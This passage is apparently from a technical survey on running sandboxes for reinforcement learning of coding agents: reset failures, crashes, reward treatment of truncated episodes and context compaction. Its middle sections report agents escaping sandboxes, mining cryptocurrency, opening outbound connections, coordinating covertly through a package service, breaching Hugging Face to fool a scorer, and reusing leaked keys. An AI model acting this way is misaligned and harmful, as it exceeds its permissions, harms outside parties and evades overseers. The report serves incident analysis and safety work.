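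Yan and colleagues warn that running `git reset` and `git clean` after a coding task does not fully restore a sandbox for reuse. These commands return the repository to its starting version and delete new files, but test runs in the researchers' grading sandboxes also changed installed packages, system and home folders, environment settings, the time zone and running processes.

In the date bug example, the agent in episode 1 might install its repaired package into a system folder. Git would restore the repository but not that folder. If the next episode's tests used the installed copy, they would pass regardless of what the agent did to the source code.

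Amazon's software therefore records a baseline of these items when it creates a grading sandbox. After each use, it restores them or deletes the sandbox. It reuses a sandbox at most eight times, and retires one whose verdict contradicts an earlier grading. The software checks only the recorded items, so it could miss a kind of change that nobody anticipated. Each agent, by contrast, works in a sandbox that no other agent has used.

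A sandbox can also contain data left behind by whoever built the task. At DeepSeek, agents build many of the training environments, and the platform saves their sandboxes as starting points for later episodes. A saved disk could easily contain the reference answer. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues give builders and later agents separate accounts and delete residual data before saving.

### Incomplete setup

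A new sandbox can also lack something that the task needs. Tencent, which moved its training sandboxes to gVisor, provides some evidence of how common such problems are. gVisor is software that puts a protective layer between a container's programs and the host machine's operating-system kernel. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports 74,379 comparisons on ten datasets. Each test case ran once under gVisor and once under the ordinary container software.

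With the ordinary software, 86.78% of cases passed. With gVisor, 85.18% passed at first and 86.91% after repairs. The engineers attribute the roughly 13% of failures without gVisor largely to unreliable tests, deficient build environments and faults in the datasets. Around half of these failures came from one dataset, to which Tencent was still adapting its evaluation software. Excluding that dataset, the failure rate without gVisor is about 7%. On SWE-rebench, the collection from which Golubev and colleagues chose their tasks, one case in six failed.

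Cases that behaved differently under the two systems often had ordinary causes, such as a wrong version of Java, a missing library or a blocked network. Some were due to gaps in gVisor itself, such as the lack of a system function for copying part of a file, which made tests fail for Syncthing, a file-synchronization program. In other cases, gVisor was wrongly suspected. An Android mail program often failed to build under gVisor because one part of the build deleted a folder while another was still writing to it. The same build also failed in five of seven runs under the ordinary software.

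If a missing library makes a task impossible in all eight sandboxes, every reward is 0 and the group produces no update. A fault in only some of the sandboxes damages training more, because the trainer then compares attempts that began from different states. Before training, Yan and colleagues confirm that each task's reference fix passes and an empty patch fails under the conditions of that training run.

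### Outside services that have changed

Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference fixes of SWE-bench Verified under several sets of conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, including 11 that changed when the sandbox had no outbound network access. An agent that wrote the reference fix could therefore receive a reward of 1 in one configuration and 0 in another.

Services also change over time. Container images usually have a readable name, called a tag, which the publisher can later attach to a different version, so two episodes that request the same tag an hour apart may start with different software. Amazon's training runs instead request images by digest, a fingerprint calculated from the contents, so the same request always yields the same image.

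Huang and colleagues warn that outages corrupt rewards, because agents fail tasks they could have done when a package server or network gateway goes down. DeepSeek runs several copies of each service, and its network redirects traffic within seconds when one copy fails. Without such backup, a five-minute outage in the date bug example would lower the rewards of any episodes that were installing the testing tool at the time.

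### Crashes in mid-episode

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe *Belayer*, a system for recovering from failures during training. They injected faults into a training run based on the GiGPO code, with a fault probability of 0.5%. About 9% of trajectories were affected, which is roughly the chance of at least one fault in 19 steps if each step has a 0.5% chance. At the same rate, a 60-turn episode would have a 26% chance of at least one fault.

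The agent may also mistake a fault for information about its task. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which an injected out-of-memory error reached the model as an ordinary observation. The model took it for a memory problem in the program it was repairing and changed its approach, so it never exposed the real bug. In a related fault, an earlier version of Amazon's sandbox software could report a failed command as successful. Yan and colleagues could not establish how often this happened.

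A crash during a command leaves it unclear whether the command had no effect, finished, or stopped halfway. Running it again could apply the same change twice. DeepSeek used to run the agent loop in the same computing job as the model, and the cluster routinely interrupted such jobs to make room for others. An interruption stopped the loop but left its sandbox running. To recover, the trainer reused the logged results of past commands instead of running them again. DeepSeek has since moved the loop out of the interruptible job, so these interruptions no longer stop it.

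Agents can cause crashes themselves. Huang and colleagues describe an agent whose text search of the entire file system reached a special system file and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another agent was supposed to send attack commands to a separate target machine but ran them in its own container, which also crashed the kernel. Containers on one machine share a kernel, so such a crash can also end the episodes of unrelated agents.

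### Retry, discard or score 0

Suppose the sandbox of episode 3 crashes just before the agent submits its correct fix, and the trainer scores the crash as 0. The rewards are now 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and their mean falls from 0.375 to 0.25. The correct work in episode 3 gets an advantage of −0.25, the same as the wrong fixes in episodes 4 and 5, instead of +0.625.

| Treatment of episode 3 | Group mean | Episodes 1 and 2 | Episode 3 | Episodes 4 to 8 |
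|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.625 | −0.375 |
| Crash scored 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Crash discarded | 0.286 | +0.714 | No update | −0.286 |
| Retry that passes | 0.375 | +0.625 | +0.625, for the new attempt | −0.375 |
| Retry that fails | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25, for the new attempt | −0.25 |

Discarding an episode when the infrastructure fails avoids punishing correct work but leaves a smaller group. Retrying restores the group to eight and assigns the reward to the actions that earned it, but it requires running another full episode. If the failure happens during grading, the agent's patch already exists, so a retry takes much less work. Amazon's trainer retries when it recognizes an infrastructure failure and draws a new sample if it still gets no verdict.

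When crashes are random, discarding or retrying the episode is better than scoring it 0. Scoring 0 also penalizes long episodes, because more turns give more chances to crash. Discarding doesn't fully remove this effect, because long episodes still go missing from the data more often.

When the agent's own actions cause crashes, counting them as failures can change which approach ranks higher. Suppose that in some episodes the agent runs all of the repository's tests in parallel, which uses up the memory and crashes the sandbox half the time. When the sandbox doesn't crash, the agent gets more information from the tests and passes 80% of the time. A more careful approach never crashes and passes 60% of the time. If crashes count as failures, the careful approach is better, because the parallel approach passes only 40% of the time overall.

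If the trainer discards crashed episodes, however, the reckless approach appears to succeed 80% of the time and the careful one 60%, so training favors the approach that crashes sandboxes. Retrying until an episode finishes has the same bias. With one retry and then a score of 0, the reckless approach succeeds 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60% of the time, the same as the careful one. Only scoring every crash as 0 correctly ranks the careful approach higher.

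The right treatment therefore depends on the cause, which the trainer may not know. The software in *Rufus-Air* records why each trajectory ended, so the trainer can tell a finished task from an exhausted budget, an overfull context or an execution failure. But "execution failure" would cover both a broken machine and the kernel crash that DeepSeek's agent triggered. A trainer could rerun the last command in a fresh sandbox, and a second crash would suggest that the command was the cause. Tan and colleagues recommend a similar test before blaming gVisor for a failure. Rerunning only the last command would miss crashes that built up over many turns.

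### Processes lost when an episode resumes

Trainers also restore sandboxes mid-episode, to recover from a crash or to continue after an interruption. Zhou and colleagues divide the state that must be saved into three parts: the text the model sees, the files, and the running processes. Common tools save only some of these. A trajectory log saves the text. Version control saves committed source code, but not installed packages or other new files. A snapshot of the container's disk saves those files too, but not the running processes.

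Suppose an agent starts a local web server in turn 12 and the trainer restores the sandbox from a disk snapshot before turn 13. The transcript still shows the server running, but the next request to it fails. The agent may then spend several turns debugging code that works.

*Belayer* freezes the container after a command finishes, saves the files and processes together, and links them to the model's text at that moment. The save counts only once both the files and the processes are completely saved. After a failure, the system restores the files, processes and text, and the model generates new actions from there instead of repeating the old ones, because a command's result may depend on when it runs. In tests, recovery was 1.5 to 3.5 times as fast as with the baseline method.

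Saving takes time, so *Belayer* does it only when the expected benefit is at least as large as the expected delay:

p × C ≥ O

Saving the sandbox's state is worthwhile when pC ≥ O, where p is the chance of a failure in the next step, C is the time needed to redo the unsaved work, and O is the delay that saving is expected to add to the episode. With a 0.5% chance of failure and 300 seconds of work to redo, saving is worthwhile if it adds no more than 1.5 seconds. Much of the saving can happen while the model writes its next action, because the sandbox is idle then.

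DeepSeek's platform preserves processes too. It freezes a paused container and moves its memory to disk. For a virtual machine, it saves both memory and files. Neither system can undo changes outside the sandbox, and the guarantee given by Zhou and colleagues explicitly excludes sandboxes that can write to remote services.

### Overload

Training creates sandboxes in bursts. In Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), each training iteration for a coding agent started 512 containers in parallel, one for each of eight attempts at 64 tasks. Other experiments ran at the same time, and the resulting thousands of containers overloaded and eventually crashed Docker, the service that creates and manages them. The developers switched to Kubernetes, which spreads containers over many machines, and loaded the images onto those machines' disks in advance.

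Yan and colleagues found that demand for sandboxes is uneven. One group of runs requested an average of 1.8 sandboxes a second, but 132 in a single second when two runs started together. Overload can also make itself worse. If a request times out, the trainer sends another, and the first sandbox may still appear later with no agent to use it. At the peak of one stress test, sandboxes outnumbered places for agents by at least 4,181. Amazon's software now limits the rate of requests and deletes or reuses sandboxes that arrive too late.

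An overloaded sandbox service can change rewards by delaying trajectories until they time out. On a hosted service that Amazon previously used, requests to close sandboxes reached about 117 a second, and trajectories timed out. If the trainer scores these trajectories 0, the reward depends partly on how busy the computers were.

### Actions that reach beyond the sandbox

A reset cannot undo what an agent has done outside its sandbox, so it depends on isolation, which can be weaker than operators believe. In a live check, Yan and colleagues found that six sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access could all reach the internet, because the standard software accepted the label without installing the rule to enforce it. In another check, an unrelated container could run commands in other agents' sandboxes, which could have changed the reward if one of them had been a grading sandbox. Amazon's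 software now rejects the label unless it installs the rule, and every command needs a token specific to its sandbox.

Alibaba discovered a more serious failure while collecting training episodes for ROME. *Let It Flow* says the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several runs, the team checked them against the training records and found that the alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

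In one episode, the agent opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The team also found that agents had mined cryptocurrency on GPUs assigned to training. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

The records link this activity to the agent's own commands but do not show why it happened. *Let It Flow* calls it a side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning. However, mining would not make a coding test pass, so it is unclear how the reward could have encouraged it. The developers responded mainly by adding training data, including tasks with hidden security hazards, such as malicious files in a repository, and example trajectories in which the agent avoids them. This training may make the behavior less likely, but it does not strengthen the boundary that failed.

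### Notes in OpenAI's package service

Agents can also leave information in a service they are allowed to use. In 2026 this happened at OpenAI, where many training and evaluation sandboxes used a shared login to install software through Artifactory, an internal package service. OpenAI reconstructed the events in a technical report.

On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible training task, which required Google Drive files the agent could not reach. The agent spent a long time looking for a way around this. It tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package service and left a file there in the process. Four days later, in another training run, an agent that needed a missing protein database left a note asking other agents to upload it. From 13 May, more agents found such notes and added their own. The shared login let them write files, so they didn't have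 to break into anything.

The notes outlasted the sandboxes of the agents that wrote them. This undermines the group comparison even when every sandbox starts from an identical disk. If the agent in episode 1 of the date-bug task left its patch in the package service and the agent in episode 5 copied it, the second agent would earn a full reward, and the update would make the model more likely to look for other agents' work.

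OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning from one of the training runs behind the model most involved in the later incident. The overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant during the run, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behavior grew out of training with an official tool for cooperation between agents, and that rewards then reinforced it. The timing fits this explanation, but there was no comparison run without the tool or the notes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

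### The Hugging Face incident

In late June, agents in a security evaluation took control of the package service, and on 4 July it stopped working. OpenAI staff had traced a security alert to the evaluation and to the agents' use of the service as a message board on 27 June, but advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new sandboxes, and resumed evaluations on 7 July.

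The next day, agents found another way to leave messages in the rebuilt service, and some reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

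The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when they had a larger budget for reasoning. Tasks they couldn't solve gave agents a reason to look for other routes, and a larger budget gave them more time to do so.

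Two researchers from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the July events. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze these records, and say the AI agents they used were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents.

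OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks online. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could fool it. Their explanation is more convincing because many of these agents were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

The board also connected agents that had never run at the same time. About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent with the same task as the board's founder received a file of the founder's research. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that set up automatic messages to report on the scorer after their own runs had ended, and others that monitored waves of container resets and posted what they learned. On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service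 and used them to regain administrator access.

### The assumption that failed

Wijk and colleagues point out that the package service was not designed to keep its users apart, although OpenAI had assumed that agents in separate sandboxes were isolated from one another. Agents could see which packages others were installing even before anyone left a message on the July board.

OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes and restricted outbound connections. High-risk code must now run in virtual machines, with one set of network controls at the sandbox and an independent set around the whole cluster. The company also suspended some training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

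OpenAI has also extended automatic monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its leading models. Staff who receive the most serious alerts can stop the experiment. The company estimates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, though it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. Some tasks still need material from the internet, and high-risk sandboxes can now get it only through a restricted cache.

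## Episodes that run out of turns, tokens or time

Three of the eight episodes on the date bug reach the 60-turn limit without submitting a patch. The trainer has to decide what reward they get, if any, and that decision also changes the advantages of the other five. The decision affects whether the policy learns to finish, to guess, or to keep going until it reaches a limit.

### Three kinds of budget

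A *turn budget* limits the number of actions. A *context budget* limits the tokens in the model's context, which include command output and the model's own writing, so printing one long log can use as many tokens as dozens of turns with little output. A *wall-clock budget* limits elapsed time.

Many training runs combine limits on turns, tokens and time. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses limits of 60 turns and 65,536 tokens during training, then 150 turns and 131,072 tokens when evaluating the finished agent. DeepSWE, a coding agent from Together AI, was trained with limits on steps and context, and a 20-minute limit for producing each episode. Its tests had another 5 minutes to run, compared with 30 in the official SWE-bench evaluation.

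An episode is truncated when it runs out of its budget of turns, tokens or time. Otherwise, it ends because the agent submits or because the task is over, for instance when an agent in a game falls into a hole. The trainer has to record whether the episode was truncated, because the number of turns alone doesn't show this. For example, an agent may submit on the last allowed turn, and Tang and colleagues count that episode as complete.

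Turn and token limits are the same on every machine, but a wall-clock limit makes the reward depend on server load, as in Amazon's overloaded sandbox service. Suppose the limit is 20 minutes and the model's server produces 50 tokens a second. Ignoring the time that commands take, the model can write 60,000 tokens. If other jobs slow the server to 25 tokens a second, it can write only 30,000. An episode that needs 40,000 tokens then runs out of time, although the same actions would have finished on a quiet server.

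Time limits on grading can also make the reward depend on how busy the machine is. DeepSWE gave a reward of 0 when the tests ran out of time, so a correct patch whose tests take four minutes on an idle machine could fail on a crowded one. Trainers still need a time limit to stop sandboxes that hang. It is safer to make that limit generous, so that episodes that are cut off usually hit the turn or token limit first, and to treat a timeout as a possible infrastructure fault.

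### Is the limit part of the task?

Reinforcement learning had this problem long before language-model agents. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two reasons for a limit. Some tasks must be done within a fixed time. Others have no deadline, and the limit exists only so that training can restart often and cover more varied situations.

If the deadline is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. A simple example has two states, A and B. The agent starts in A, where it can wait for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. In B, every further step gives a reward of -1, and the agent cannot leave. The best plan is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that cannot tell the last step from the others can do no better than always wait.

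The choice between checking again and submitting similarly depends on how many turns are left. More checks are sensible with 30 turns left, but using the last turn for them forfeits the reward, which is how episode 8 of the date bug ends. An agent that sees its whole history could count the turns it has used, but it also has to know the limit, so the usual remedy is to state the remaining turns in the prompt.

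If the limit is only a training device, the cut-off should not count as the end. Pardo and colleagues use the critic's prediction in place of the rewards that the agent never had time to collect. The value that the critic learns to predict for a state is

- r, if the episode genuinely ended after this step;
- r + γ V(s′), if it continued or ran out of time,

where r is the immediate reward, γ the discount, and V(s′) the predicted value of the next state. They call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*. With it, a simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million. A robot that was trained to cover as much ground as possible in a fixed time, and was told the time left, learned to throw itself forward just before the end. That is the right behavior for a race and useless for walking on.

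Suppose a critic predicts a reward of 0.8 both before and after the last turn of episode 8. Treating the cut-off as failure gives that turn an advantage of 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Bootstrapping gives 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, which is fairer but relies on the critic's estimate for an unfinished repair. Without a discount, bootstrapping also gives the agent no reason to submit, because waiting in a promising state does not reduce its return.

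GRPO has no critic to supply such a prediction. The trainer has to give a truncated episode some reward or leave it out.

### Four treatments of the date bug

The table shows the advantages under four treatments, without division by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of episodes 6, 7 and 8 | Group mean | Episodes 1, 2, 3 (correct) | Episodes 4, 5 (wrong) | Episodes 6, 7 (still broken) | Episode 8 (fixed, not submitted) |
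|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score them 0 | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.375 |
| Mask them, but count them as 0 in the mean | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | No update | No update |
| Drop them altogether | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 | No update | No update |
| Grade the code as it stands | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

A little algebra shows how hard the first three treatments push the policy to finish. Let F be the share of episodes that finish, here 5/8, and p the share of finished episodes that pass, here 3/5. The overall success rate is F × p = 0.375. If the trainer updates only on finished episodes and subtracts a baseline b, the average update in a large group is

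∇(F × p) − b∇F = F∇p + (p − b)∇F

The first term on the right improves the patches that the agent submits. The second term makes finishing more likely, with weight p − b. Masking uses b = 0.375, which leaves a weight of 0.225. Dropping uses b = 0.6, so the weight is 0. When the trainer scores unfinished episodes 0 and updates on them too, the baseline term cancels over the whole group, so the weight is 0.6.

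Scoring unfinished episodes 0 therefore mainly teaches the agent to finish in time, but it also teaches the agent to guess. A wrong patch and no patch both score 0, so an agent on its last turn loses no reward by submitting whatever it has. Golubev and colleagues at Nebius write that a pass-or-fail reward encourages agents to submit "at any cost", even when success is unlikely.

Masking keeps some incentive to finish, but leaves the agent better off running out of turns than submitting a wrong patch. Dropping removes the incentive completely. If the agents in episodes 4 and 5 had continued to the limit, every remaining episode would have passed and the policy would have scored perfectly. The risk is that the agent learns to submit only when the task is easy.

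Grading the code as it stands gives episode 8 credit for its fix. This suits a product that collects the agent's files at the deadline whether or not the agent declares itself done. But it gives the agent no reason to submit, and it can reward an agent whose files happen to be correct at the cut-off.

None of the four treatments gives an agent a reason to stop when a task is impossible. Every attempt at such a task fails, so no treatment produces an update, and training doesn't discourage the kind of persistence that OpenAI's agents showed on tasks they could not solve.

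### DeepSWE's case for masking

DeepSWE is the best-known coding agent trained with masked truncation. Together AI and Agentica, a research group, trained it from the open model Qwen3-32B using reinforcement learning alone, without first training on example solutions. They trained it for six days on 64 GPUs, using about 4,500 tasks from the R2E-Gym collection. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2% with one attempt per task. Choosing among 16 attempts using trained models and generated tests raised the score to 59%.

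The recipe modifies GRPO in several ways:

- The upper clipping bound is higher than the lower one, so unlikely tokens can gain probability faster.
- There is no penalty for moving away from the starting model and no bonus for varied output. The developers found that such a bonus eventually made the output more and more random until training collapsed.
- The advantage is not divided by the standard deviation.
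- The update divides by the maximum context length instead of each episode's own length, so that it no longer favors long wrong answers.
- Each episode's baseline is the average of the *other* episodes in its group. In the date bug this changes +0.625 to +0.714 and otherwise leaves the pattern alone.
- The loss mask covers every token of an episode that reaches the context limit, the step limit or the time limit. The developers call this *compact filtering*.

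In a comparison using a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, compact filtering prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. The developers' explanation is that agents sometimes find a correct patch without knowing it. An agent might fix the bug in its first ten steps, then edit unrelated files until it reaches the limit, and still pass the tests. Rewarding that episode also reinforces the aimless editing. Rewarding only submitted work gives the agent a reason to test its patch and decide that it is finished.

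This explanation is a reason not to grade the code as it stands. It does not apply to a trainer that scores truncated episodes 0, because a lucky patch would then get no reward. The developers also credit the filter with shifting effort from long thinking within a step to more steps per episode. Their evidence is a run with the filter on, in which responses got shorter and episodes got more steps, so it cannot show that the filter caused the change.

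### Nebius's case against discarding

Golubev and colleagues came to a different view in their own training run. Many of their overlong episodes came from agents stuck in a loop, repeating much the same commands. Discarding these episodes removes the examples from which the policy could learn that looping fails, so loops can become more frequent as training goes on. Golubev and colleagues also warn that hand-made filters change the data, so that it no longer represents what the policy does.

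They kept the long episodes and added a penalty to the test reward R:

R_final = R + R_length

R_length = 0 if the episode has fewer than L turns, and otherwise (L − n) / (T_max − L)

Here n is the number of turns, L is the threshold where the penalty begins, and T_max is the turn limit. L was 10 in both stages, and T_max was 40 in the first and 80 in the second. A 25-turn episode lost 0.5 in the first stage. The penalty reaches 1 at the limit, so a correct patch submitted on the last turn earns no more than a wrong one submitted within the first ten turns.

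Applied to the date bug, with T_max = 60, L = 10 and some invented episode lengths, the formula gives these results:

| Episode | Turns | Test reward | Penalty | Final reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | +1.025 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | +0.825 |
| 3 | 40 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.4 | +0.625 |
| 4 | 20 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.025 |
| 5 | 30 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.175 |
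| 6, 7, 8 | 60 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.775 |

The looping episodes now get the strongest negative push, but episode 4, in which the agent quickly submitted a wrong patch, gets a slightly positive one. If all eight episodes fail, their rewards differ only by the penalty, so the update favors whichever failed soonest. This teaches the agent to give up early, which is useful on an impossible task but harmful on a hard, solvable one.

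In the second stage, the Nebius agent's episodes grew longer on average and more of them ended with a submission, so the agent was not simply submitting sooner. The doubled turn limit reduced the penalty for each extra turn, which may have helped.

### What would decide between them

DeepSWE objects to rewarding truncated episodes, while Nebius warns against leaving them unpunished. Both could be right, in which case scoring unfinished episodes 0 or below would avoid both problems but lead to more guessing. The evidence for each view is limited, since DeepSWE's comparison used one smaller model and Nebius reports the looping as an observation, without a controlled comparison.

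A decisive experiment would train the same model on the same tasks under each treatment, with several runs of each, since collapse can depend on chance. Besides the success rate, it would measure the share of episodes that are truncated, the share of truncated episodes that repeat earlier commands, and the share of submissions that are wrong. If Nebius is right, repetition should rise under masking and stay low under a score of 0. If DeepSWE's explanation is right, masking should have little advantage over a score of 0, because neither rewards lucky patches. The result may also depend on why episodes run out. Truncated episodes are useful negative examples if most of the agents are looping, but punishing them teaches the wrong behavior if most are making steady progress on long tasks.

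Automatic messages can also interrupt loops during an episode. Tang and colleagues let one AI model improve another agent's tools during training, and it added messages that point out repeated actions and remind the agent to save some turns for checking and submitting. Its first set of changes included search and reading tools that return less text, which leaves more of the context window for the repair. That set raised the pass rate by 13.7% relative to the previous tools.

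### Pausing an episode and resuming it later

In a synchronous system, training waits for all episodes to end, so the slowest one delays the rest, as Golubev and colleagues note about their own system. If an unfinished episode is worth continuing, a trainer can avoid the wait by saving its text and sandbox, updating the weights with the finished episodes, and resuming the saved one in a later round.

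The resumed episode then contains tokens from different versions of the policy. The trainer has to store each token's probability from when the model generated it, or the ratio ρ will be wrong. Short episodes finish first, so a trainer that uses whatever is ready will bias early training towards them. With GRPO, one paused episode delays its whole group, because the advantages depend on all eight rewards.

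Pausing helps when time runs out. It does nothing for an episode whose text no longer fits in front of the model.

### Summarizing the context

When the text is nearly full, software can replace the older part with something shorter and let the agent carry on. This is called *context compaction*. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, make it part of training:

1. The model works normally until fewer than 10,240 tokens of its context remain.
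2. The software adds an instruction to summarize the work so far, including the goal, the completed steps, the unresolved errors and the likely next steps.
3. The model writes the summary.
4. The software builds a new, shorter context from the system prompt, the summary and the last two turns in full. The agent continues from there, and the sandbox stays as it was.

Up to three compactions let an agent with an 80,000-token context work through as many as 320,000 tokens.

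The quality of the summary affects how often the agent succeeds. In one experiment, researchers kept the same model as the agent and changed only the model that wrote its summaries. On a sample of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the success rate ranged from 49.0% with the weakest summarizer to 55.5% with the best. A summary that leaves out a file path or a failed command can lead the agent to repeat work.

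### How the reward reaches the summary

Summaries have no test of their own, and Li and colleagues chose not to score them separately because a hand-made measure might not match what the agent needs later. Instead, they treat the summary's tokens as actions of the policy, like any command, and train them with the final task reward, so summaries that help the agent succeed become more likely.

*SUPO*, which predates CompactionRL, does a simple version of this with GRPO. If the agent in episode 1 had compacted its context halfway, the work before the summary, the summary and the work after it would all get +0.625. CompactionRL uses a critic instead, because episodes with compactions vary widely in length and waiting for a full group wastes time. Each episode also continues from a different summary after a compaction, and a critic can take that into account, unlike a group average.

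Dividing an episode into segments creates two further problems. One is weight. If the trainer averages within each segment first, a token in a 1,000-token summary counts 20 times as much as one in a 20,000-token stretch of work. CompactionRL averages over all tokens equally. The other is distance. If the trainer handles each segment separately, the final reward appears at the end of every segment, as though success had followed immediately. CompactionRL therefore multiplies the advantages in a segment by

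(γλ)^N

where N is the number of trained tokens in later segments and λ is a number just below 1 that reduces credit over distance. With γ = 1 and λ = 1 − 1/45,000, for example, a summary with 20,000 trained tokens after it keeps 64% of its advantage. This is an approximation, which the researchers chose because it lets them process segments in parallel.

The results for two models, in percent of tasks solved with compaction switched on, were:

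| Training | GLM-4.5-Air, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.5-Air, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-4.7-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | GLM-4.7-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.8 | 21.3 | 50.5 | 13.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without compaction | 62.5 | 23.6 | 48.2 | 12.4 |
| CompactionRL, summary tokens masked | 64.5 | 21.7 | 54.5 | 12.4 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 | 26.2 | 56.0 | 20.2 |

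Training on the summaries added less than 2 points on SWE-bench Verified but 4.5 and 7.8 points on the terminal tasks. Summaries grew longer and more detailed with this training, and shorter without it. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the smaller model perform worse with compaction than it had before training, although it improved the model's performance without compaction.

With GLM-4.5-Air, SUPO reached 61.8% and 21.3%. CompactionRL's score on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.4 points without the equal weighting of tokens and by 3.4 points without the distance correction. The reported spread comes from repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

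Part of the gain depends on working with summaries. The CompactionRL model scored 61.8% on SWE-bench Verified when given a single context of 160,000 tokens and no compaction, below the 64.0% of a model trained with that longer context. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation, but their method is used in training the open model GLM-5.2.

### Keeping a trail to the original turns

A summary also hides which earlier turns mattered. *ECHO* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that agents trained with rolling summaries took more turns and wrote longer responses as training went on, possibly because the shared advantage reinforces redundant searches along with useful ones.

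In ECHO, the model writes a short note after each turn and labels it with the turn's number. When the context fills up, the model chooses which notes to keep in view, and the rest stay in an archive. After a successful episode, ECHO gives credit to the last segment, the notes chosen there, the turns those notes came from and the act of choosing them, but not to a search whose note went unused.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches, ECHO reached 43.4%, compared with 36.1% for SUPO and 28.9% for GRPO, and it used fewer turns than SUPO. However, ECHO keeps only the positive part of each advantage, so it learns nothing directly from failed episodes, the same problem that worried the Nebius team.

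### Slicing a trajectory

Agents that operate desktop software fill their context quickly because every observation is a screenshot. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule to replace old screenshots with short placeholders, instead of writing a summary, and keeps the task description and recent screenshots in full.

For training, they cut each episode into several overlapping *slices* that each fit the context limit. A late slice still begins with the task and ends with the recent turns, so training can use late actions as well as early ones. Since a rule does the shortening, the model writes no summary that the reward could influence. However, the model loses any detail visible only in an old screenshot unless it wrote that detail down.

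The larger model rose from 62.2% to 72.6% on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks, though this gain reflects 10,858 new training tasks as well as the slicing. During training, the agents also began to issue several actions in one call, which shortened trajectories by 33 to 45% at the same level of success. A turn limit therefore restricts a trained agent less than it would if each turn held only one action.

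### Gains that depend on the turn budget

Agents are usually trained and tested under the same generous limits, which makes it easy to miss how much their improvement depends on those limits. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, from November 2026, examines this dependence using *Pass@(K,T)*, the probability that at least one of K attempts succeeds when each may take at most T turns.

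Three of the eight episodes of the date bug succeed at T = 60, so the estimated chance of success in one attempt is 3/8, or 37.5%. For two attempts, it is one minus the chance of drawing two failures, 1 − (5/8 × 4/7), or 64%.

The experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The main tasks were programming problems with test feedback after each submission (DeepCoder-MT), calls to software tools (BFCL), database queries (InterCode-SQL) and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into holes. With a full turn budget, the trained models beat their starting models at every number of attempts up to 128. Earlier work on single answers had found that the advantage of reinforcement learning disappears when the starting model gets enough attempts.

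With fewer turns, the advantage shrank and sometimes reversed. On the programming problems, the larger model's score rose from 56.8% to 66.5% with all ten turns and eight attempts, but fell from 42.8% to 31.5% with a quarter of the turns. Each problem can in principle be solved with a single submission, so the tighter limit did not make the tasks impossible.

Part of the drop may have occurred because the model had never seen a task that began with so few turns. The prompt always stated the number of turns, but ordinary training used only the full budget.

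### Better recovery, but not better single steps

To find out what had improved, the researchers compared single actions. They put the starting model and the trained model in the same state, drew 16 actions from each and scored them. In FrozenLake, the score was the exact value of the move, which they could calculate. In the programming task, it was the share of tests that the submitted code passed.

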